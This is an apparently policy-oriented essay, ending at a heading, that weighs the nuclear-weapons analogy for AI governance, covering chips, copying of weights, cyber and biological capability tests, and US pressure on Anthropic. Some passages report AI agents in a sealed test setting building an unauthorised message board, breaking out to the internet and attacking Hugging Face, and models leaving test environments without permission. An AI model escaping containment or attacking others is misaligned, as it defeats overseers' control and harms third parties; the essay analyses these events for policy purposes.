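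Governments intervened largely because of who the foreign customers were. Bull had made artillery for the American military with public money, and he went to prison for selling the same kind of expertise to South Africa. OTRAG's rocket tests in Libya caused more alarm than tests in West Germany would have. But most of Khan's suppliers, who helped Libya towards a nuclear bomb, spent little or no time in prison after conviction, because governments cared more about stopping the shipments than about punishing the sellers.

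Loyalty to the home state could protect a person, as it did Khan, whom many Pakistanis regard as a national hero. Being useful to a powerful state protected people nearly as well. The Tinners had broken the laws of their own country, Switzerland, but the United States defended them because they had become its informants. This protection could lapse, however. Bull went to prison despite his earlier service to the American military.

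Intent mattered a great deal in court, but prosecutors struggled to prove it. Suppliers could say that their pipes were for a refinery, and some believed it. No one could dispute Aum's intentions after it used its weapon, and it was the only one of these ventures whose members the state executed. The American government had likewise been patient with firms such as NUMEC, which showed no sign of wanting a bomb for themselves.

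A venture's visibility affected when governments responded more than how harshly. Kayser launched his rockets in front of a president, so diplomats began to work against him while the rockets could barely climb 30 kilometres, and they did not need to arrest anyone. Khan's suppliers hid among ordinary exporters, and Aum built its factory on private religious land. A colleague of Khan's in the Netherlands and Aum's neighbours near Mount Fuji noticed early, but the authorities who heard their warnings did not act in time.

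## Where does the comparison hold and where does it fail?

Most critics of the nuclear comparison ask whether a treaty could stop advanced AI from spreading between countries. Inside its own borders, a government has other ways to control a company, such as sending inspectors, refusing permits and arresting people. A difference between AI and nuclear weapons that makes a treaty unworkable can therefore have little effect on domestic control. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons.

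### Chips and fissile material

In AI Frontiers in June 2025, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two specialists in military technology, made the best-known case against applying the nuclear model to AI. They describe the non-proliferation system as an export cartel whose members supply nuclear material to countries that want electricity and deny it to those that want bombs. A cartel works only if its members control something that outsiders need and cannot get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition, and Horowitz and Kahn argue that nothing in AI does.

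Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to fissile material, because their supply is concentrated. Taiwan's TSMC dominates production and depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips into China, and export controls give Chinese firms a strong reason to develop their own. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that the controls can delay the technology's spread but cannot stop it. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same hardware.

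Physics limits how little uranium-235 a bomb can use, but nobody knows how little hardware a given AI capability might need. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel says the cost of a given level of capability falls tenfold each year. If training costs fell at that rate, a capability that cost a billion dollars to create today would cost a million in three years. A rule that covered only the largest computing projects would soon fail to cover projects that could create that capability.

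Horowitz and Kahn somewhat overstate the contrast between AI and nuclear weapons, because the nuclear chokepoint weakened too. By 1960 the centrifuge had made a small, hidden enrichment plant feasible. American officials turned to secrecy because the cost and size of the plants no longer offered enough protection against proliferation.

Other critics of the analogy accept that chips are a partial chokepoint. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think governments can control compute, and note that the United States and China have more than two-thirds of the world's supply. A *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026, which the news site Minval published in Russian, describes a proposal by Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind to allow powerful chips only to states that regulate AI adequately at home. A government would therefore have to control its own companies before it could qualify.

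Hardware gives a government much more power over a domestic company than over a foreign rival. China can build a chip industry in response to export controls, but an AI developer would struggle to do the same. Its data centres are also large and need a lot of electricity. Patel points out that the US government controls permits for power generation and has contracts with the technology companies that supply Anthropic with chips and funding. The government could require those companies to drop Anthropic. So although the weakness of chips as a chokepoint is a serious objection to an AI non-proliferation treaty, it is a poor reason to think a company could hold out against Washington.

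### Copying and custody

Moving reactors, centrifuges or nuclear fuel across a border is hard to hide, and a finished bomb still needs a missile or an aircraft to deliver it. A developer cannot recall an AI model's weights after publishing them. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new data.

Inspectors at NUMEC could tell that something was wrong by comparing the uranium the company had received with what remained. An inventory would not reveal the theft of an AI model, because a thief can copy the model and leave the original in place. The government must therefore prevent the theft, for example by vetting staff and imposing security rules. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite such measures. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study Hatz reviews, concludes that the main ideas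 behind powerful AI would leak even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos, and that rival teams would stay close behind.

Because AI weights can be copied, a state also gains something different by seizing a company. If Truman had confiscated the bombs of the imaginary McBombalds Corporation, he would have both armed the government and disarmed the company. A government that wants access to AI can demand a copy of the weights and let the company keep operating. To disarm the company, it would have to find every copy. Ben Thompson doesn't distinguish between gaining access and disarming the company in his forecast, but demanding a copy is much milder than a takeover.

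Rebecca Gibbons compares the two technologies on what the US military calls surety, which means keeping nuclear weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control". AI companies make their money by distributing models widely. Gibbons quotes the *Foreign Affairs* essay's claim that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability. She acknowledges that companies have delayed or limited some releases. But she argues that if the models pose the existential threat some experts claim, they need the same surety as nuclear weapons, and she doubts anyone can provide it.

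Her main example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in a sealed computing environment. The designers had set a task they believed was impossible. The agents set up an unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They then exploited a weakness to reach the internet and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to get the information they needed.

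Unlike a warhead, an advanced AI system might try to escape. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that nuclear security is ultimately about controlling people, while AI safety also requires controlling a system that might outwit its makers. This counts against one argument for state ownership. A government that took over OpenAI could stop it from releasing models to the public, but it would still have to contain the agents, and armed guards would not help with that.

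### Who holds the technology and who built it

In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Nine have them today. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* attributes this mainly to most governments weighing the costs and benefits and deciding not to build them. The *Foreign Affairs* essay gives a mixture of reasons. Sweden and Switzerland gave up their programmes because of the cost, and South Korea and Taiwan yielded to intense American pressure. South Africa built six warheads and later dismantled them. But India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined enough to withstand the pressure, and the treaty system could not stop them.

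The essay argues from this history that admirers of nuclear governance give it too much credit. This history is also relevant to the number of AI developers. Many states chose not to acquire nuclear weapons because a bomb was expensive and caused trouble with allies, whereas companies build AI models because customers pay for them. Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments produced two.

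Because several companies hold similar models, a government gains little by taking over one of them. This makes industry-wide rules and a licence that every developer needs more attractive.

AI's private origin would also make it harder for a government to monopolize than nuclear technology was. In 1946 Congress mostly had to keep what the government already owned. To monopolize AI, a government would have to buy or seize the technology from its owners, and it would probably face far larger claims for compensation than those of the few inventors whose patents Congress revoked. AI researchers have also built on models that others published openly, whereas the state isolated the scientists of the Manhattan Project, as the Modern War Institute notes.

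President Roosevelt had no American bomb industry to take over when he started the Manhattan Project. A president who started a similar project for AI now would have to absorb the existing AI companies or compete with them for staff and chips. People who call for such a project tend to overlook this difference. Gibbons, who thinks such analogies are steering policy off course, notes that Albert Einstein came to see his 1939 letter to Roosevelt as his biggest regret. Leo Szilard had written the letter to warn that Germany might be building a uranium bomb. Gibbons wants policy to give the government time to deal with the dangers of AI, which is hard to reconcile with a crash programme.

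Gibbons finds the comparison more useful as a warning about concentrated power. The US president alone can order a nuclear strike, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, whereas AI executives answer to investors. She concludes that "corporate goodwill is not a sound policy option" and calls for oversight and regulation of every developer. Her argument supports an outside check on releases, which a government can impose without owning the company.

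### Speed and detection

A country either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't, and having even an old, crude one changes how other states treat it. Horowitz and Kahn cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as evidence of how much that threshold matters. AI, by contrast, becomes more valuable gradually as models improve, so a government watching a company has no obvious moment to act. Congress could define an atomic weapon and forbid private parties to own one, but a legal definition of a dangerous model may need revision every year. The *Foreign Affairs* essay adds that companies develop the technology faster than states can regulate it.

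Fast progress also makes AI models less worth seizing. A properly maintained nuclear weapon from the 1950s could still destroy a city, whereas a confiscated model would soon fall behind its competitors unless skilled people kept improving it. The government would therefore need the researchers' cooperation more than it would need the model files. That favours long contracts like those the Atomic Energy Commission had with its operators, under which the companies kept their staff and the state set the objectives.

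Nuclear progress is also easier to detect than AI progress. In 1949, British and American aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet test, though some senior officials in Washington doubted the result until they saw further intelligence. The Modern War Institute expects no comparable way to detect superintelligence. Governments might recognise it only gradually. Cheap, capable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek have already surprised American observers.

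This is a severe problem for an arms control agreement, since neither side will hold back unless it can tell whether the other is cheating. A company's own government has an easier task because it can demand records, question employees and station inspectors in the building. Inspectors still have to understand what they find. Japanese police scientists found sarin residue near Aum Shinrikyo's compound four months before the subway attack.

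### No Hiroshima

AI has not yet caused a disaster that the public would compare with the atomic bombings of 1945. The *Foreign Affairs* essay considers recent reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that advanced models had left their test environments and reached the internet without permission. These incidents worried the US government, but they caused no large-scale damage and were remote from most people's lives. The essay therefore argues that they are unlikely to create enough political pressure to build and maintain a system of oversight.

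CISAC warns against assuming that AI's effects would be as sudden as those of a nuclear strike, because this could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. The harm could instead build up slowly as the technology spreads, in which case there may never be one event that changes everyone's mind.

The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made extraordinary laws possible. Congress created a state monopoly within a year, and Hatz notes that plans for international control received serious attention between 1944 and 1951, when they would normally have seemed naive. Without a comparable shock, legislators are less likely to forbid companies to own advanced AI, and governments are less likely to accept foreign inspectors.

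Officials can act with much less public support if they already have the legal power. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission stopped private centrifuge research that had hurt nobody, using powers Congress had granted because of the bomb. Without such a law for AI, officials have to adapt statutes written for other purposes. Patel points out that the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with a 2018 law meant to keep components from the Chinese company Huawei out of military equipment, and with the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for directing private industry. Without an AI event comparable to Hiroshima, companies may therefore avoid a permanent state monopoly but remain exposed to improvised pressure.

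### A factory that makes cars and bombs

The range of civilian uses is the most awkward difference for both sides. In *Anthropic Thinks AI Might Destroy the Economy. It’s Building It Anyway* (March 2026), the podcaster Derek Thompson (not the Ben Thompson who predicted the state's reaction) questioned Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. He said American law forbids private companies to build nuclear weapons, and asked why companies should be free to build AI for profit if AI is just like nuclear weapons.

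Clark replied by comparing AI to a single factory that produces cars, scooters, animals and nuclear bombs. He said society has to decide how to govern such factories and how people may use their products. He added that earlier industries were simpler because they built particular technologies for particular purposes.

The image of a factory that makes both scooters and bombs is a good answer to the claim that AI is simply a weapon, but it doesn't show that governments should leave Anthropic alone. No government would ignore a real bomb factory just because it mostly made scooters. It would stop the bomb production and, if it couldn't do that separately, might close the whole plant. Clark seems to accept the need for control, since he asks how to govern the factories as well as their products.

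A private uranium enrichment plant is a closer precedent for an AI developer than a private bomb-maker would be. American companies may own such plants under licence, and the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

The regulator of an enrichment plant can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring the enrichment. Klyman and Piliero argue that nothing similar separates peaceful AI from harmful AI, since a system that helps scientists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. An AI regulator could still issue licences, but it would have to test many abilities separately and judge how well the safeguards worked, so a licence would guarantee less than one for an enrichment plant.

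Horowitz and Kahn go further and say that AI is "not a weapon at all". They observe that having more physics PhDs can also help a country acquire weapons of mass destruction, yet governments don't regulate advanced degrees as they do weapons. In making this comparison, they underestimate the effect of copying, which they stress elsewhere in the article. A university takes years to train one physicist, and that physicist can refuse to help a terrorist. If a model had the same knowledge and no effective safeguards, anyone with a copy could use it.

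They recommend that governments build on existing bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. The ordinary regulation they prefer can still be strict. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, can keep a new medicine off the market until its maker shows that it is safe and effective.

Patel compares AI to industrialisation itself. He argues that Ben Thompson's logic would have let governments during the Industrial Revolution requisition any factory and destroy any business that refused to comply. Free societies instead banned or regulated particular destructive uses, even though industrialisation eventually produced chemical weapons, aerial bombing and the atomic bomb. Patel would treat AI the same way, outlawing acts that should be illegal for a human too, such as cyberattacks, and restricting the government's use of AI for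 surveillance.

Patel is right that a technology's worst product cannot by itself justify state control of everything the technology makes. But his historical example also weakens his case. Governments controlled the material and plants needed to make atomic bombs, and for a time even the information, instead of relying on a ban on their use, because punishing someone after a nuclear explosion would be too late. The same reasoning applies to any AI system that could help a small group start an epidemic. Patel's approach is much more convincing for crimes such as fraud, where the police can catch offenders and courts can compensate victims.

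Chakravorti (2026) argues, to the contrary, that AI should be compared to nuclear weapons rather than the Industrial Revolution. He points to systemic risk, the need for coordination, and early years of brinkmanship and inadequate institutions. These similarities may well justify talks between governments, but they give a state little reason to own an AI company, because they concern the political circumstances in which both technologies appeared.

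Others use the analogy only to think more clearly. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The game can describe competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, or between Washington and Beijing, without any assumption that an AI model resembles a warhead. RWTH Aachen's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory* likewise draws lessons rather than blueprints from nuclear history. It notes that states adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable ones.

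### Which differences protect a company?

The same difference can have quite separate effects on a treaty and on a government's power over a company at home.

| Difference from nuclear weapons | For a treaty between states | For control of a domestic company |
|---|---|---|
| Chips are a weaker chokepoint | Serious: rivals can smuggle or make them | Minor: the company needs local power and suppliers |
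| Weights are easy to copy | Serious: a transfer may leave no trace | Serious: seizure can miss copies, though the state can demand one |
| Many companies hold similar models | Moderate: two states have most of the compute | Serious: one takeover achieves little |
| Private companies built it | Moderate: states must first bind their own firms | Serious: the state must buy or take what it never owned |
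| Models improve quickly | Serious: agreed limits go out of date | Serious: a seized model loses value |
| Progress is hard to detect | Serious: states cannot verify compliance | Minor: the state can send inspectors |
| No event like Hiroshima | Serious: governments lack a shared motive | Moderate: it hinders new laws more than executive action |
| Civilian uses are very wide | Serious: states will not give them up | Serious: a ban or takeover harms other customers |

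The differences between AI and nuclear weapons that matter most for a company make a government takeover more expensive or less useful, but they do little to protect the company from regulation. A government can license a developer, inspect its security and block a dangerous release without finding every copy of a model or running the business. Critics of the nuclear comparison therefore have a better case against Ben Thompson's prediction of seizure or destruction than against his prediction that companies will have to submit.

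Even the case against seizure depends on continued competition. Patel says he opposes taking AI out of private hands mainly because he expects many companies to remain competitive. He agrees that if a single entity could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and its lead were so large that it might take over the world, it could not be a private company. Horowitz and Kahn consider superintelligence ambiguous and unproven, but they allow that it might give its creator a lasting advantage and so make AI more like nuclear weapons. The government could not then turn to another supplier, and the leading model would not soon become obsolete. A seized company would still be hard to run well, but the government might accept the losses to remove a rival.

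## Are today's AI systems dangerous enough for the comparison?

A government might accept the drawbacks of taking over a leading AI company if the company's models amounted to a weapon of mass destruction. Ben Thompson conceded in March 2026 that the models of the time did not. Developers have since built much stronger models, and outside testers have measured what some of them can do.

### What would count as weapons-grade

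A nuclear weapon has four properties that give a state reason to keep it out of private hands, and each can serve as a criterion for AI:

- **Scale of harm.** One holder could kill thousands of people, or shut down a country's essential services for a long time.
- **Reliability.** The capability works on the targets its holder chooses, often enough to plan around.
- **Lack of defence.** The target can't block the attack or recover quickly at a bearable cost, even with some warning.
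- **Scarcity.** Few parties have the capability, and others can't soon acquire it.

A capability does not have to match nuclear weapons on every criterion for the comparison to hold. UN Resolution 1540 covers chemical weapons as well as nuclear ones, even though gas masks give some protection against chemical weapons and Aum Shinrikyo's sarin killed far fewer people than the sect had hoped. Only the scale of possible harm seems essential. A stealth aircraft is rare, reliable and hard to stop, but people don't regard a company that builds one as having a weapon of mass destruction.

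Scarcity matters for a different reason, which is that a state gains little by seizing one holder of a dangerous capability when many others remain. Scarcity doesn't make an attack any worse, and a plague that anyone could make would be more frightening than one that only two laboratories could make.

### Breaking into computer networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model must break into. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

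AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the range's security. The designers did not plant a route for models to find. Each model's only goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and it had no human help.

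AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy cybersecurity simulation in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while an unrelated fault cut short one further run. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

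Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against cyberattack. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system was responding to intruders. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the most recent updates. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they still had no login details. The network was small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

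Lack of internet access also held the models back, and AISI thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might have improved their results.

Because the test was run without safeguards, it overstates what a criminal could do with the public version, since a criminal would have to get around them. OpenAI could switch the safeguards off, so testing without them is right for Thompson's forecast, which concerns the developer as a rival to the state. The absence of human defenders is a more serious limitation, since an army or an intelligence agency would have many of them.

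Twelve successes in a row are also weaker evidence of reliability than they look. A model that failed one run in five would still succeed in all 12 about 7 per cent of the time, and every run took place on the same network. Success rates are lower on more varied targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that the security firm ran with OpenAI, using challenges built on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38 per cent) and none at the highest difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34.

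OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Zero Energy comes close to testing the second ability directly, though only in simulation. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

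The jump in ability began earlier in the year, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to measure it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes between finding a software flaw and exploiting it, which means turning it into a working attack. For exploitation, the researchers combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. They estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

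Epoch found the gain in discovering flaws much harder to judge. In May, recorded serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations were 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that its developers had already checked with several AI scanners. Epoch concluded that the model's practical advantage in discovery was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

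Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that early users in May still thought these models needed skilled people to direct them and check their work. That view is now partly out of date, since both Astra models worked alone for many hours in the December test.

None of these tests measured harm to the public. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the NCSC handled 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026, including attacks made without AI. The agency expects an AI-powered attack on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years and considers China the state best placed to carry one out, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. An attack on hospitals or power stations could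 kill people. But disabling a country's electricity for weeks is a large step beyond controlling a simulated company, and no published test has covered that step.

### The codes that protect the internet

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers made the discoveries separately in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers.

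Officials had already confirmed part of this. On 2 December, three American agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards, according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026). A day later, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that the discovery was new and valid. He would not say which algorithms it affected or whether an attack would need a quantum computer, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026).

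The official timetables are slower than the companies' own. NCSC chief executive Richard Horne advised organisations to finish their most urgent changes by the start of 2031. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years switching their own systems, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. They know what the weaknesses are, so this faster schedule is some evidence that they take them seriously, though they may also be hurrying because AI companies are unusually attractive targets for spies.

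Anthropic had separately published four papers on lattice cryptography a few days earlier, including a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Vadim Lyubashevsky, a cryptographer at IBM, said the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number more than 300 digits long, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

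The undisclosed weaknesses are the evidence from 2026 that best fits the idea of a private firm holding a strategic secret. For a time, two companies apparently knew something about the security of the internet that the American and British governments did not. If anyone can turn the weaknesses into a practical attack, an intelligence agency would pay a great deal for them. But the harm would come from stolen secrets and forged identities, and the new standards already provide a partial defence. Foreign states are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and the new standards can't protect messages they have already copied.

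The secret may not stay limited to a few holders either. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, and they note in their statement that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the American agencies expect such capabilities to spread to criminals and hostile states.

### Biological weapons

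Biology is the most plausible way an AI model could lead to mass death, but the public evidence for this risk is weaker. In June Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" those in cybersecurity, which suggests he did not think they had fully arrived.

His company had been taking precautions for a year by then. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons. It now offers its strongest public model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2, for general use, has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests with both peaceful and harmful uses from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. These precautions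 show that the developers take the danger seriously, but not how great it is. If a company cannot rule out a risk, its tests were inconclusive and did not show that a novice could succeed.

Some older studies did try to measure how much AI helps novices. AISI reported in December 2025 that novices with AI models were much more likely than novices with only the internet to write workable plans for a difficult virology task. In mid-2025 the research organisation Active Site tested practical work rather than planning. It had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks of the kind involved in work with viruses, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet group completed the core set, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

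The laboratory trial is the best evidence that practical skill is a real barrier, but it is quickly becoming outdated because its models were several generations behind GPT-6 Astra. The participants were also beginners, so the trial provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skill and might need help with only a few hard steps.

### AI that speeds up AI research

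METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published an assessment based on Anthropic's internal data on 5 November 2026. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Five days later, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

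Criteria such as scale of harm don't apply directly to faster research, because it isn't a weapon. But faster research does give governments less time to prepare for models that meet those criteria. It might also make the strongest models scarcer if one company's advances kept speeding up its research until nobody could catch up. METR's estimate doesn't show that this is happening, because it compares Anthropic with its own past, and Anthropic's rivals also use AI in their research.

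### What defenders gain

The French technology site Clubic reported that public records for 2026 listed more than 100,000 software flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent.

That figure is only partly reassuring. If the share stays the same while the total number of flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from perhaps 700 to 1,400. The figure also leaves out flaws that attackers have found and kept secret. It is still good evidence that not every flaw an AI model finds will soon become an attack.

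Defenders can use the same models to find and fix vulnerabilities. TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive'* reports that Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview, after an earlier Claude model had found 22 in a previous version. British government pilot schemes have used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in public systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nothing similar happened with nuclear weapons, because owning them does not help a city survive a nuclear attack.

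But fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported that, by VulnCheck's count, Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. The NCSC now advises organisations to install fixes within hours, which a hospital with 20-year-old equipment is very unlikely to manage. Horne argues that AI has not produced new ways to attack, and that the danger comes from weaknesses organisations have tolerated for too long. If he is right, the lack of defence is partly due to underfunding and neglect, which a government could reduce without intervening in AI companies.

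### How long the leaders stay ahead

Only OpenAI's two models have solved Zero Energy, but AISI has not yet reported results on it for other companies' frontier models. Any lead OpenAI has is probably short. Haigh, citing AISI's work, said that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months and that anyone would probably be able to download models with Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

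The leading open-weight models come from China, and the British and American governments already test some Chinese models for hacking ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81 per cent on one hacking test, against 33 per cent for its predecessor. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the score from 90.5 per cent. The model's weights became public on 4 November, and people who download them may be able to undo that reduction by fine-tuning. The score also can't show how Kimi would do on Zero Energy, which is a much longer task.

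The gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months does not. If the leading models improve twice as fast as before, a developer five months behind now is missing as much progress as one ten months behind was earlier. Even so, a government that took over every American developer would probably gain less than a year of exclusive access to any given level of ability, unless it could also stop foreign companies from catching up. Those months may be valuable to defenders, which is one argument for the release restrictions the US government imposed in 2026.

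### Which criteria are met?

| Capability | Scale of harm | Reliability | Lack of defence | Scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Unmet: no test shows mass death or lasting national disruption | Partly met: perfect on one simulated network, 38 per cent on varied challenges | Partly met: fixes exist but arrive slowly | Partly met: a lead of months |
| Breaking cryptography | Unmet on what is public | Unknown: the methods are secret | Partly met: new standards exist, but can't protect copied messages | Partly met: at least two companies |
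| Biological weapons | Met, if an attack succeeded | Unmet on what is public | Partly met: vaccines can take months | Unclear: few public results compare models |

No capability in the table meets all four criteria. A biological attack would do the most harm, but there is little evidence that AI makes one achievable. The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, which would probably do much less harm than a nuclear weapon. Writers who call AI as dangerous as nuclear weapons often combine the death toll of a pandemic with AI test scores on hacking, but no published result supports combining them.

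Thompson's premise therefore does not describe the models tested so far. It has become more plausible as a forecast since he made it, because models went from a weakly defended network to a hardened one in eight months. Amodei's suggestion that models may come to resemble nuclear material is also still a forecast. Scarcity is the hardest criterion to satisfy for long, because open-weight models would have to stop catching up.

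## What have governments done to AI developers so far?

The US government began to use its legal powers against AI developers before any model had met the criteria for a weapon of mass destruction. Between February and July 2026, it threatened to compel one company to supply its product, excluded it from defence work, and made it withdraw its two best models. Congress had passed no law for such cases, so officials relied on laws on defence production, government purchasing and exports.

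### The uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's policy for military customers let them use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon finds and kills its targets without human involvement.

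The Pentagon accepted these limits twice, according to an interview with Dean Ball, the main staff author of the Trump administration's AI action plan (Hoover Institution, 2026). The Biden administration agreed to them in the summer of 2024, and a year later Trump's Pentagon expanded the contract to as much as $200 million on very similar terms. It also gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting the company for 18 months.

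Ball says the Pentagon changed its mind when Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, reviewed the contracts in the autumn of 2025. Officials then told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

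The word "lawful" matters most for surveillance. Ball explains that many phone apps sell their users' location data, which government agencies can legally buy, and that national security law often doesn't count this as surveillance. Analysts have had time to study only a few important people this way, but AI could do it for whole populations. Amodei argued in an email to Michael that AI makes surveillance possible in ways that "existing law was not written to address". A contract that allowed everything lawful would therefore allow much of what most people call mass surveillance.

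Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because it thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to do the job safely, given the harm a mistake might cause. As models improved, that objection would weaken, but the surveillance problem would get worse.

The Pentagon held that the law and elected leaders, not a supplier, should set the limits on military action. Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". Ball accepts that the principle sounds intuitive but says that clauses permitting all lawful uses are abnormal in defence contracts. A missile contract, for example, doesn't include one. He adds that the administration decides for itself what is lawful until a court stops it.

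### The Defense Production Act

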